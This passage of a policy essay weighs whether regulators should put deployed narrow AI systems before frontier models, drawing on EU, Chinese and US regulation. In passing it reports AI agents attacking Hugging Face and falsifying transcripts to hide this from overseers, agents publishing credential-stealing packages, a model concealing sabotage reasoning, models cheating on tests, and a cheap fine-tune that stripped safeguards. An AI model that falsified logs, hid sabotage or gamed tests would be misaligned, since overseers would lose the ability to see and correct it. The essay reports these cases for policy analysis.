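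*Engineering a Safer World*, an essay that takes its title from a book by Nancy Leveson, explains how the approach works. Its author did this kind of risk modelling at AISI in 2024. Engineers, company boards, regulators and anyone else responsible for safety need to observe what is happening, understand it, decide what to do and be able to act. An analyst asks how each of these four functions could fail at every level, from the people who monitor an AI agent up to the government. A company observes its agents mainly through logs, so false logs would leave it unable to see what the agents are doing. A regulator might have good information but too few people to analyse it. Loss of control then looks more like a series of failures at several levels, each making the next more likely, than a single moment.

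The essay also notes that a capable AI agent, unlike a faulty aircraft wing, can interfere with the people and systems that are supposed to control it, at any level. Safety analysis then has to borrow from security, where the analyst assumes an opponent. The falsified transcripts in the Hugging Face incident are a small, real example of an agent interfering with what its overseers could observe. The analysis can show that the logs need protection, but it does not by itself supply a way to protect them. It also does not solve the problem of speed. The essay quotes Leveson's observation that safety standards can take years to develop or change.

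Each increment must also be small enough that its failures are survivable. The incidents of July 2026 were survivable, and investigators could study them afterwards. This is good evidence for learning from failures, but these failures came from the strongest models, so a regulator that had put off work on those models would have learned nothing from them first-hand.

### Narrow systems that could cause a catastrophe

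People who raise this objection tend to assume that narrow systems pose only mild risks. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues otherwise. An expert who wanted to make a new biological weapon would need only a model with strong abilities in biology, not AGI, and a damaging cyberattack would not require general intelligence either. According to the article, if AI keeps improving faster in some fields than in others, the first society-wide risks are likely to come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous field and mediocre in the rest. Critch and Krueger also argue that AI could threaten human survival without ever reaching human-level or fully general intelligence.

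If they are right, the number of things a system can do is a poor guide to how much harm it can cause, and a government that ignored a biology model because it was narrow would make a serious mistake. But this supports the deployed-first view less than it seems to, because the reason to worry about such a model has little to do with past failures in use. The model may work perfectly for thousands of scientists and also for one person who intends harm. A regulator would have to assess its abilities and decide who may use it before it was widely available, which is how people propose to govern the strongest general-purpose models. The sixty staff would learn little about how to do this from a welfare scoring program.

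Transformer accepts that some dangers, including loss of control, depend on AGI. The Hugging Face attack makes it doubtful that loss of control does. OpenAI could stop its agents once it knew what they were doing, so this was not loss of control in the full sense. But for about a week it did not know, and that situation arose without AGI.

### If "deployed" includes general-purpose models

The objection is strongest against the narrow reading of the deployed-first view. On the broad reading, the regulator also studies chatbots and AI agents in use, so it can examine test awareness and the spread of cheating directly. Vaid's experiments used released models with no special training. The operating-domain problem also becomes easier, because usage records show which tasks people give a model and how often.

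The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* recommends a shift in this direction. It argues that tests before release are necessary but no longer sufficient as the main means of control, and recommends putting more weight on staged releases, live monitoring, incident handling and requiring developers to renew their permission to operate. This resembles the broad reading, but it is a way of governing the strongest models rather than a task to complete before governing them.

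Focusing on deployed systems also leaves out some of the most important evidence. The Hugging Face attack, AISI's incident and Anthropic's four cases all happened during testing, and OpenAI's agents included a prototype that the company used only internally. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) observes that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building their systems. A regulator with authority only over products in use could not have inspected the test in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, even though the victim was an outside company.

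Findings may not carry over from one general-purpose model to the next, either. AISI examined cases in which a model's earlier work had included reasoning about sabotage and the model then continued it. Anthropic's Mythos Preview presented its work as harmless, contrary to its own reasoning, in 65 per cent of such cases. The figure for two slightly older Anthropic models was 5 to 8 per cent, and AISI could not explain the jump. In another example, peralice wrote that models often do not stop cheating when a test is obvious, and Fable 5.2 provided a counterexample four days later. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses experience with earlier models to argue that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in newer ones, but lists the possibility of sudden changes with scale among its assessment's limitations.

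## The case for doing both at once

Some writers argue that neither job has to come first. Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024), in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, argue that governments can act on present and future harms together. People who take this view argue that many measures reduce both kinds of harm, that present harms can help to cause a catastrophe, and that people who fear different things can still support the same law. If they are right, governments need not delay rules for stronger models, and it matters much less where the sixty staff begin.

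### Measures that serve both ends

Tokson, Arbel and Lin, three American law professors, want regulators to oversee AI at every stage, from design and training to release and later changes. Two of their examples show why they would start so early. Amazon trained a hiring program on past decisions that had favoured men, and the program marked down women. Their longer article, *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Arbel, Tokson and Lin, 2024), describes how OpenAI researchers accidentally reversed the sign of a training score, and a language model learned to write whatever people rated worst while the researchers slept. Biased hiring is a present harm, while a model that pursues the opposite of its designers' goal is what many people fear from future AI. Both faults arose in training, so inspecting only the finished products would be too late to prevent them.

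Red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, also serves both goals. It can reveal that a chatbot insults people, how easily someone could manipulate it and how much dangerous information it would give away. Tokson and colleagues make a similar argument about liability. If the maker of a self-driving car has to pay for crashes, it has a reason to test the car carefully in new surroundings, and they expect this to encourage care more widely. However, Arbel and colleagues warn that lawsuits will not be enough, because courts are overworked, harms are hard to trace and penalties may be too small. Liability is also weakest against the largest harms, since a company cannot pay more than it owns.

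They therefore favour requiring companies to get a licence before developing a new AI system or putting one to a new use. Licences would cover both kinds of harm, but others, such as Narayanan and Kapoor, oppose them.

Brauner and Chan trace the overlap to shared causes. Developers cannot reliably make AI do what they intend, and competition pushes companies to release it too early. One American health program was meant to direct care to the patients who needed it most, but it measured need by past spending. The health system had spent less on Black patients, so the program underrated their needs. This is the same kind of mistake as the flawed score in the boat-racing game. Brauner and Chan concede that work on present harms sometimes differs from work on preventing extinction.

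### Incident reporting for a sepsis alarm and a frontier model

Under the European Union's AI Act, one definition of a "serious incident" applies both to AI systems with a set purpose and to frontier models, the strongest general-purpose models of their time. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that legislators wrote the definition for the former and did not adapt it when they added rules for models after ChatGPT. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to:

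- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

If a sepsis alarm misses a patient who then dies untreated, the death meets the definition of a serious incident. But the definition hardly fits the attack on Hugging Face, in which nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed. The attack did harm a company's computer systems, but "property" in the definition seems to mean physical objects. OpenAI reported the attack anyway. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines also include serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

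LawAI wants to amend California's reporting law, which has a similar gap even though its drafters wrote it for frontier models. Its proposal would require developers to report near misses, as well as any case where a model got around its controls or carried out a cyberattack on its own, even if no harm followed.

That rule would work badly for a sepsis alarm. The first version of Epic's alarm missed 1,709 septic patients at the University of Michigan in less than a year. Reporting each miss would have meant about five reports a day, and almost none would have been useful on its own. A regulator would learn more from a regular count of misses, alerts and patients. But an escape by AI agents calls for a detailed investigation of one event, and LawAI wants developers to preserve the evidence for five years.

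The duty also has to begin at different times for narrow and more capable systems. A sepsis alarm cannot hurt a patient until a hospital uses it, so a rule that applies once the product is on the market is early enough. But the Hugging Face attack was carried out mainly by an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the AI Act may not cover such models. LawAI therefore wants California to place the duty on the developer, regardless of which of its models is involved.

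Tokson and colleagues expect rules on present harms to lay the groundwork for later ones, because lawmakers can amend an existing law instead of starting again. The European Union extended its law this way. Frontier developers now have a duty to report, but the definition they must apply was written for other systems.

### Testing before release

To learn how often a sepsis alarm fails in ordinary use, a hospital can test it on the records of its own past patients and count the mistakes. Someone testing a frontier model also needs to know the worst that a determined person could get out of the model.

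Arbel and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked a language model from Meta how to obtain live 1918 influenza virus in order to release it. The model refused. The researchers then spent about $200 on further training that removed its safeguards, and it gave step-by-step advice. Meta had spent an estimated $5 million training the model. Testing the model only as Meta released it would have missed this danger. A hospital testing its sepsis alarm has no comparable reason to retrain it first.

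The same failure rate can also mean different things. Suppose a sepsis alarm misses one septic patient in 1,000, and a chatbot gives dangerous instructions in one of every 1,000 attempts to get them. A hospital with 200 septic patients a year would miss one about every five years. An attacker can keep asking, and if each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

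1 − 0.999ⁿ

If a system fails on average once in 1,000 independent attempts, an attacker has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success after 1,000 attempts and a 95 per cent chance after 3,000. That failure rate might be very good for a hospital, but it gives almost no protection against an attacker who can keep trying.

Testing frontier systems can also be dangerous. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so testers need secure computers and people to watch the agents. A hospital needs neither to test an alarm on stored records, because that test harms nobody.

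| | Sepsis alarm | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Useful incident report | Regular counts of misses, alerts and patients | Full account of one event, even without harm |
| When reporting must begin | When hospitals start to use it | During training and internal use |
| Main question in testing | How often does it fail in ordinary use? | What is the worst someone could make it do? |
| Version to test | The one the hospital will use | That one, and versions without safeguards |
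| Danger of the test itself | Almost none | Agents may escape or attack outsiders |

One law could still contain both duties. It could require companies to test and report, let a regulator appoint outside experts, and set penalties for hiding results. Tokson and colleagues are right about these shared provisions, but the forms, tests and most of the expertise would have to differ between the two duties. A hospital that gives its doctors a general-purpose chatbot would need some of both kinds.

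### Present harms as a cause of catastrophe

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, borrow the idea of a risk factor from the philosopher Toby Ord. A risk factor may not be a catastrophe itself, but it makes one more likely or harder to deal with. For example, let s be the chance of a terrible pandemic in a given year and f the chance that society fails to contain it. The yearly risk of an uncontained pandemic is s × f. If s is 1 per cent and false claims about vaccines raise f from 1 to 2 per cent, the risk doubles from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000, although the virus is no more dangerous. (The numbers are invented.)

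Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe several ways that current AI could make catastrophe more likely. Algorithms that choose what people see online can spread false claims and deepen political divisions, which makes it harder to respond to a pandemic or to climate change. Competition over AI between nuclear powers can raise the chance of a first strike and tempt developers to neglect safety as they approach AGI. None of this requires AI beyond what existed in 2022. But they present these effects as hypotheses and do not measure how strong any of them is. They also set aside the ways AI could reduce these risks, so their analysis cannot show whether AI makes catastrophe more likely overall.

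Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two accounts of how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. On the usual "decisive" account, the catastrophe comes abruptly, typically from a superintelligent system. On the "accumulative" account, many smaller disruptions weaken economies, governments and public trust until a shock that society could once have survived causes a permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh imagines an example in 2040, after years of AI-driven manipulation, surveillance and unemployment. A cyberattack cuts off power on three continents, markets crash, distrust hampers the recovery, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

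One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, citing COVID-19. The pandemic did show how fast a disruption can spread, but most societies recovered, so it is poor evidence that a collapse would be permanent. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh agrees that the complexity is real and calls for better monitoring and for simulations to test the hypothesis.

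If the accumulative account is right, someone who cares only about extinction has a reason to work on some present harms. But the paths to catastrophe that both papers describe run mainly through social media, surveillance, cyberattacks and the economy. A welfare scoring program might contribute by eroding trust in government, but a sepsis alarm that misses patients could hardly do so. So the argument gives the sixty staff a reason to study some deployed systems but not others.

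Kasirzadeh's essay also does little to show that the same measures would address both decisive and accumulative risks. It recommends central control of advanced AI for decisive risks, similar to the controls on nuclear weapons, and a network of bodies for accumulative risks that would monitor different sectors and share data, as financial regulators do. A government can adopt both approaches, but it has to fund each of them.

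### Agreement without shared reasons

Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, calls the camps "presentists" and "futurists" and thinks they are arguing with the wrong people. Baum would redraw the line between those who develop AI to benefit society and those who develop it for its own sake. Baum also proposes that the camps cooperate in three areas:

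- *Norms.* Researchers who learn to care about the social effects of today's AI may keep caring as AI advances.
- *Technical research.* A 2016 list of problems in preventing AI accidents won praise from both camps, because the problems matter for weak and strong systems alike.
- *Policy.* Lawyers and officials who learn about AI now will be better prepared for what comes later.

Baum adds that emphasising near-term AI will often help, because researchers and officials are more interested in it. This is close to the deployed-first view, but Baum offers it as a tactic for winning support. The advice was better in 2018 than it is now, because officials now discuss superintelligence in public.

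Constitutional lawyers call a bargain of this kind an "incompletely theorised agreement", in which people agree on a rule without agreeing on the reasons for it. Someone who fears biased welfare scoring and someone who fears loss of control can both vote for outside audits of AI. The bargain works best for passing a law. When the sixty staff have to decide which system to audit first, they face the question that the legislators left open.

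### Whether fear of extinction reduces concern about present harms

Critics of the 2023 extinction statement feared that it would distract people from harms already under way. In one version of this argument, set out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), talk of extinction increases excitement about AI and investment in it, which in turn distract from present harms. Each step is open to doubt. For instance, the launch of ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the talk of extinction.

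Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of existential risk changes what people worry about. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants saw five news headlines with short introductions about extinction risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI, except for a control group, which saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated AI's ability to cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

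The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings compared with the control group. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

| Rating | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* (February) | +0.25* |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* (February) | +0.12 |
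| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

The fall of 0.42 in May is the only result that looks like distraction, and it narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction. The larger June experiment did not reproduce it. The published figures for June imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely. People in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to cause it.

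This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people care less about present harms, but it does not show what years of such coverage would do. The participants also gave ratings, so they could score every risk highly, whereas a finance ministry has to divide a limited budget. In a University of Zurich announcement, Hoes was more cautious than the paper's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research, similarly finds that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open its effect on funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

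Tokson and colleagues predict instead that fear of catastrophe will bring money and political support to AI regulation in general. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, give a reason to doubt this prediction. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rose when the messages dealt with nearby harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. They write that campaigns about extinction had not produced lasting mobilisation. If they are right, extinction warnings may not distract the public much, but may not rally it either.

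### Money, staff and legislative time

In *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?* (2018), the AI researcher Viktoriya Krakovna argued that the two causes hardly competed for money. Krakovna pointed out that donors such as Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy paid for work on advanced AI because it interested them, and would have been unlikely to fund anything else. Krakovna described the funding as "two growing pies that don't overlap very much" rather than one fixed pie. This weakens the complaint by Loi and colleagues about Open Philanthropy's $336 million, because most of that money might never have gone to work on welfare scoring.

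Some later grants fit Krakovna's argument. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. That is about four times as much per year as its 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. But a few grants cannot show what donors would have given if nobody had talked about extinction. Krakovna's argument also concerns private donors with fixed interests, so it may not apply to a government dividing its tax revenue.

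There is less evidence about staff. Krakovna judged that few researchers had left other work for advanced AI safety, but the field was tiny then. Arbel and colleagues cite a March 2023 *Financial Times* report that large technology companies were cutting their AI ethics staff, but the extinction statement came two months later, so it cannot have caused those cuts.

Krakovna did accept that the causes compete for media attention, and would have been happy for journalists to stop writing about superintelligence and cover present-day AI instead. The causes can also compete for space on official agendas. *Big bang, low bar* reports that human extinction from AI had been discussed in the White House and 10 Downing Street by the time of Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Three of the summit's four sessions on risk covered misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and only one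 covered effects on society, such as threats to democracy and civil rights. The British government said that other international bodies were already dealing with bias and misinformation. A House of Lords committee later called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, though its warning doesn't show that policymakers had been distracted.

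Legislators' attention to AI has grown quickly. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that American state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before, on subjects from deepfakes and biased decisions to rogue AI. *When it comes to AI, we need to stop regulating tools* (The AI Journal, 2026) puts the figure for 2026 at 1,500, with much of the year left. So bills on deployed systems and bills on more capable AI have not simply replaced one another. But bills are easy to introduce, and only about one in eight of those from 2025 became law. If the two kinds of bill compete, it is more likely to be for committee time and votes, which these totals do not measure.

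### Agencies that have to choose

Defenders of the deployed-first view can accept most of this and still reply that small agencies have to choose. A legislature can put both duties in one law, and private donations can grow, but an inspector who spends a day on hospital records cannot spend that day reading an AI agent's logs. The regulator can share its lawyers and computer systems between the two jobs, but not many of its technical experts, because testing and reporting differ so much between an alarm and a frontier model.

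Having to choose does not mean putting everyone on one job. Suppose the benefit of each job grows with the square root of the number of people doing it, because the first few find the worst faults, and hospital work is worth twice as much for the same number of people. With x staff on hospitals, the total benefit is

2√x + √(60 − x)

The benefit is greatest when x is 48. Putting 48 people on hospitals and 12 on frontier models gives 17.3, compared with 15.5 if all sixty work on hospitals. Even a regulator that accepts the priority claim should then do some of both. But if a frontier team needed at least 40 people to be of any use, the best split between the two would give only 15.3, and the regulator should keep all sixty on hospitals.

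A small country may also be able to rely on others for some of the testing. A frontier model is largely the same wherever people use it, so other governments can learn a good deal from a careful test in Britain. But nobody abroad will test a sepsis alarm on the small country's own patients, and the tests of Epic's second version showed that local results matter. A small agency therefore has good reason to put deployed narrow systems first, but only if some other government tests the frontier models and shares what it finds. Sharing is still uneven. The European Union may pass some of what it learns from incident reports to American regulators. California may send reports to the federal government, but LawAI considers it only arguable that the state may send them to other states.

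## The order governments have followed

China regulated narrow systems first and later reused some of those tools for chatbots. The European Union also drafted its rules for narrow systems first, but its duties for general-purpose models took effect sooner. The US federal government restricted two of the world's strongest models without having a general law on narrow AI.

If the prerequisite claim is true, governments that skipped the work on narrow systems should have made mistakes with stronger models that this work would have prevented. Comparing a few jurisdictions cannot settle the matter, because they differ in much besides the order of their laws, but their mistakes are on record and researchers can examine what caused each one.

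### The European Union

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft sorted uses of AI by risk, banning a few, putting strict duties on "high-risk" ones and leaving most alone. It had no provisions on general-purpose models. *AI Act at risk* (2023), a briefing by the law firm Taylor Wessing, dates the first calls for such provisions to August 2021 and reports that Slovenia added an article on these models while it chaired the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) attributes the provisions to the language models that appeared in late 2022. Both accounts can be right if Slovenia raised the subject and ChatGPT later made it urgent.

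The final law, which the EU published in July 2024, has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. The term covers models about as capable as the most advanced ones. As *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains, the law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

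In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bans on certain practices | February 2025 | Unchanged | Yes |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged | Yes |
| Powers to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged | Yes |
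| Ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 | Yes |
| Duties for listed high-risk uses | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | No |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | No |

Under the EU AI Act's original timetable, the rules for general-purpose models were to apply one year before those for the listed high-risk uses and two years before those for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus lengthened these gaps to 28 months and three years.

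The regulator's three examples fall under different parts of this timetable. Welfare scoring is on the list of high-risk uses, so the duties for it start in December 2027. A sepsis alarm will usually count as a medical device, which puts it in the last row. Driver assistance is mostly outside the Act, because the EU regulates vehicles under separate laws and plans to add matching requirements to them later.

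Legislators explained the postponement in the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). They wrote that the technical standards, official guidance and national authorities needed to enforce the duties were all late, and that keeping the old date would have raised companies' costs too much.

The standards matter because a company that follows one can presume that it meets the corresponding legal duty. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the emergency measures they then adopted, under which a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed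 drafts and the standards would be ready by the end of 2026. By October 2026 one standard had appeared, on quality management in companies that provide AI. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reports that several are not due until April 2027.

The difficulty was partly technical. The newsletter writer adamleonsmith points out that the EU had asked for standards in areas with no state of the art, and that the unusually large and diverse committee was slow to agree. Narrow systems have a long record of use, but after more than three years the experts still had not turned that record into agreed technical requirements, which counts somewhat against the argument from knowledge. If the EU had delayed the duties for general-purpose models until those for narrow systems applied, developers of the strongest models would have had no such duties until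 at least December 2027.

Member states also missed a deadline. They were due to tell the Commission by August 2025 which office would be their contact point for enforcement, but only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026, according to the Chinese business news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Yicai, 2026). None of this suggests that work on general-purpose models had taken staff from work on narrow systems. The standards bodies and national governments caused the delays, while the Commission's AI Office enforces the chapter on models.

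The postponement has a lasting effect, because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin can generally stay on sale without meeting them unless its design changes significantly. A company therefore has a reason to launch early and avoid significant design changes. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but also criticizes the changes as "more cosmetic than real" because they delay the duties without fixing the problem.

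The EU now governs general-purpose models, while its main rules for narrow systems do not yet apply. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Stan (2026) also reported, in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, that the unit that evaluates the models had 36 people.

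According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent safety incidents, including how many had happened and what the companies had changed in response. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also summarises an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complained that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations and asked the EU to build the capacity to check them.

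The chapter on general-purpose models has at least three faults with different causes. The first is its definition of a serious incident, which fits the Hugging Face attack badly because legislators wrote it for narrow systems. The fault came from reusing earlier work rather than from a lack of it. California's law on the strongest models has a similar gap, which suggests that neither group of drafters had thought enough about incidents that end without a death. They could have learned to do so from aviation, where people were reporting near misses long before anyone built a sepsis alarm.

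The second fault is that the chapter regulates "models", a choice that *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* calls reasonable when the EU drafted the law but now a liability. An agent's danger can depend on its tools, its permissions and the other agents it works with, as well as on the model inside it. The code of practice supplementing the chapter is meant to cover this gap. More experience with narrow systems might have helped the drafters, since safety engineers have long insisted on studying a component in its surroundings. But the original draft of the Act already regulated whole systems, and the drafters departed from that approach for general-purpose models.

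The prerequisite claim is most plausible for the third fault, the reliance on developers' declarations. Inspectors who had spent several years checking high-risk systems might be better at demanding evidence and spotting gaps in it. They would still need access to the models and people able to test them, and hospital inspections would provide neither.

The ban on AI-made sexual images came about differently. Legislators added it in July 2026, and it began to apply less than five months later. These tools were already hurting people, and nobody had to calculate how often before deciding to ban the practice. The ban applies the broad reading of the deployed-first view to generative AI already in use.

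### China

China is the clearest case of a government that regulated narrow systems first. Sheehan (2023) explains in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* that its motive was mainly political. From 2017 the Communist Party worried that recommendation algorithms, such as those that pick news stories in ByteDance's apps, were weakening its control over public discussion. Officials took up other concerns during drafting. For instance, after journalists and academics documented how delivery apps pushed couriers into dangerous work, officials added protections for workers whose schedules an algorithm sets.

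*Recommendation algorithms.* The first binding rules, published on 31 December 2021 and in effect from March 2022, created the algorithm registry. A company whose algorithm could influence public opinion or mobilise people had to report how it worked and which data had trained it, and submit a security self-assessment. The filing was due within ten working days after the service launched, so the registry at first covered products already in use and gave officials no say over their launch.

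*Synthetic media.* The second set of rules, finished on 25 November 2022, covered text, sound, images and video that AI generates or alters, and was aimed mainly at deepfakes. It repeated the requirements to register and to assess security, and added labels for synthetic content that might mislead people. OpenAI launched ChatGPT five days after the rules were finished. Their wording already covered most generative AI, but officials soon judged them insufficient. Labels are more useful for fake videos than for essays, general-purpose systems raise wider concerns than deepfakes do, and the rules applied only to services provided over the internet.

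The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), published a draft of the third set of rules, on generative AI, in April 2023 and a much less restrictive final version in July. The final version again required, in nearly the same words, that public-facing services register their algorithms and undergo a security assessment.

Officials changed how the old tools worked in practice, though the laws alone don't show it. In *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, the pseudonymous Bit Wise compared official documents with spring 2024 interviews with lawyers who had guided companies through the process. The lawyers described two systems running side by side: the original registration, which had become largely a formality, and a much harder one that officials had added for public-facing generative AI. Under the second, a company must submit its list of blocked keywords and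 the questions it uses for its own tests. It also gives the authorities test accounts before launch, and they may send the model back for several rounds of further training until they are satisfied.

| | Recommendation algorithms | Synthetic media | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm registry | Created | Reused | Reused |
| Security assessment | Required | Reused | Reused, then supplemented |
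| Labels on synthetic content | No | Created | Reused for images and video |
| Official testing before launch | No | No | Added |

The interviews are limited evidence because the lawyers contradicted one another on some points and agreed that the procedure kept changing. Among scholars, Angela Huyue Zhang describes the procedure as a filing requirement, while Sheehan thinks officials run it more like a licensing system. For public-facing chatbots, the accounts of repeated testing fit Sheehan's description better.

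A legal clause, a filing system and a group of officials who knew the companies carried over from narrow systems to chatbots. Sheehan calls the registry "regulatory scaffolding" that makes each later rule easier to build. The officials also learned. When CAC staff first met companies about their filings, they reportedly "displayed little understanding of the technical details", and company representatives had to explain their products with metaphors. This is the best evidence for the institutional argument in any of these jurisdictions, because the same agency practised on narrow systems before it dealt with chatbots.

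But officials introduced the most demanding part of the process, testing a model before the public can use it, when they met a technology for which self-assessment seemed too weak. It did not come from the work on recommendation algorithms. The registry also caused some trouble because it records algorithms, and some companies had to complete more than five filings for a single app. With general-purpose AI, by contrast, one model is used in many products. Baidu filed its ERNIE model twice, once for consumers and once for business customers.

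Experience did not prevent a backlog either. One lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling with the number of filings and was considering limiting fuller checks to riskier models.

By August 2024 the CAC had accepted 190 models. Outsiders can't calculate a rejection rate because the CAC does not publish failures, and a company that falls short can adjust its model and try again. The insiders Bit Wise interviewed agreed that the tests focus on content. A model could pass them by avoiding forbidden political subjects and still be good at breaking into computer networks.

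China has begun to discuss the larger dangers. According to Compliance Week, its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, names loss of control as a risk and calls for "circuit breakers" under human authority, but is not binding. The forum post *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* finds in the same body of guidance a concern about AI that helps people build weapons of mass destruction or that copies itself without permission. Compliance Week argues that officials could add tests for dangerous abilities to the existing filing, which would take new technical standards but no new legal theory. The filing was still mandatory in June 2026, according to Sabio's *What is China's AI Algorithm Filing?*. If officials do extend it, a filing first made for news feeds will save them some work on the strongest models, though they would still have to design the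 tests.

### The United States

American agencies regulate narrow AI mostly through older laws. The Food and Drug Administration reviews AI in medical devices, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration oversees it in cars. Some states and cities have passed new laws. Since July 2023 New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias every year and to publish a summary. In May 2024 Colorado passed a broad law on automated decisions in areas such as jobs, housing and health care, but in 2025 its legislators postponed the start from February to June 2026.

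California reversed the expected order by putting duties on developers of the strongest AI models before businesses had to comply with the main duties in its general rules on automated decisions. After the governor vetoed SB 1047, the state passed a lighter law on the strongest models, in force since January 2026, that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. The state's privacy regulator has also written the general rules on automated decisions, but their main duties do not apply until January 2027. California already had discrimination laws that applied to software, so it did not regulate the strongest models first in every sense. New York State's law on the strongest models, signed in December 2025, is also due to start in January 2027.

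The federal government acted suddenly in 2026. In April Anthropic announced that its model Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review. Developers may give the government access to an advanced model for up to 30 days before release, mainly so officials can look for cyber and national security dangers. The order states that it creates no compulsory licence (HSF Kramer, *License to model*, 2026).

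Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check the nationality of so many users, so it shut the models down for everyone, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). The department relied on export controls, which normally govern the transfer of sensitive goods and technology. An article in Lawfare says the government had never before enforced them to control access to an AI model. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted organisations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

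Anthropic's models returned on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, which Lawfare published in October. The voluntary review continues, but in November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

Here a government quickly controlled stronger models without first working through the risks of narrow ones, but it did so badly in several respects. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, it never published the order to Anthropic, so other developers could not learn what would bring the same response. A restriction on foreigners became a worldwide shutdown. The Harvard Law Review found the law a strained fit because the department had previously said that potential access to technology does not count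 as releasing it, and someone with access to a model has only potential access to answers that do not exist yet. The government might have had a stronger legal basis if it had listed the models themselves as controlled items, but in May 2025 it had withdrawn the rule that would have created a category for them.

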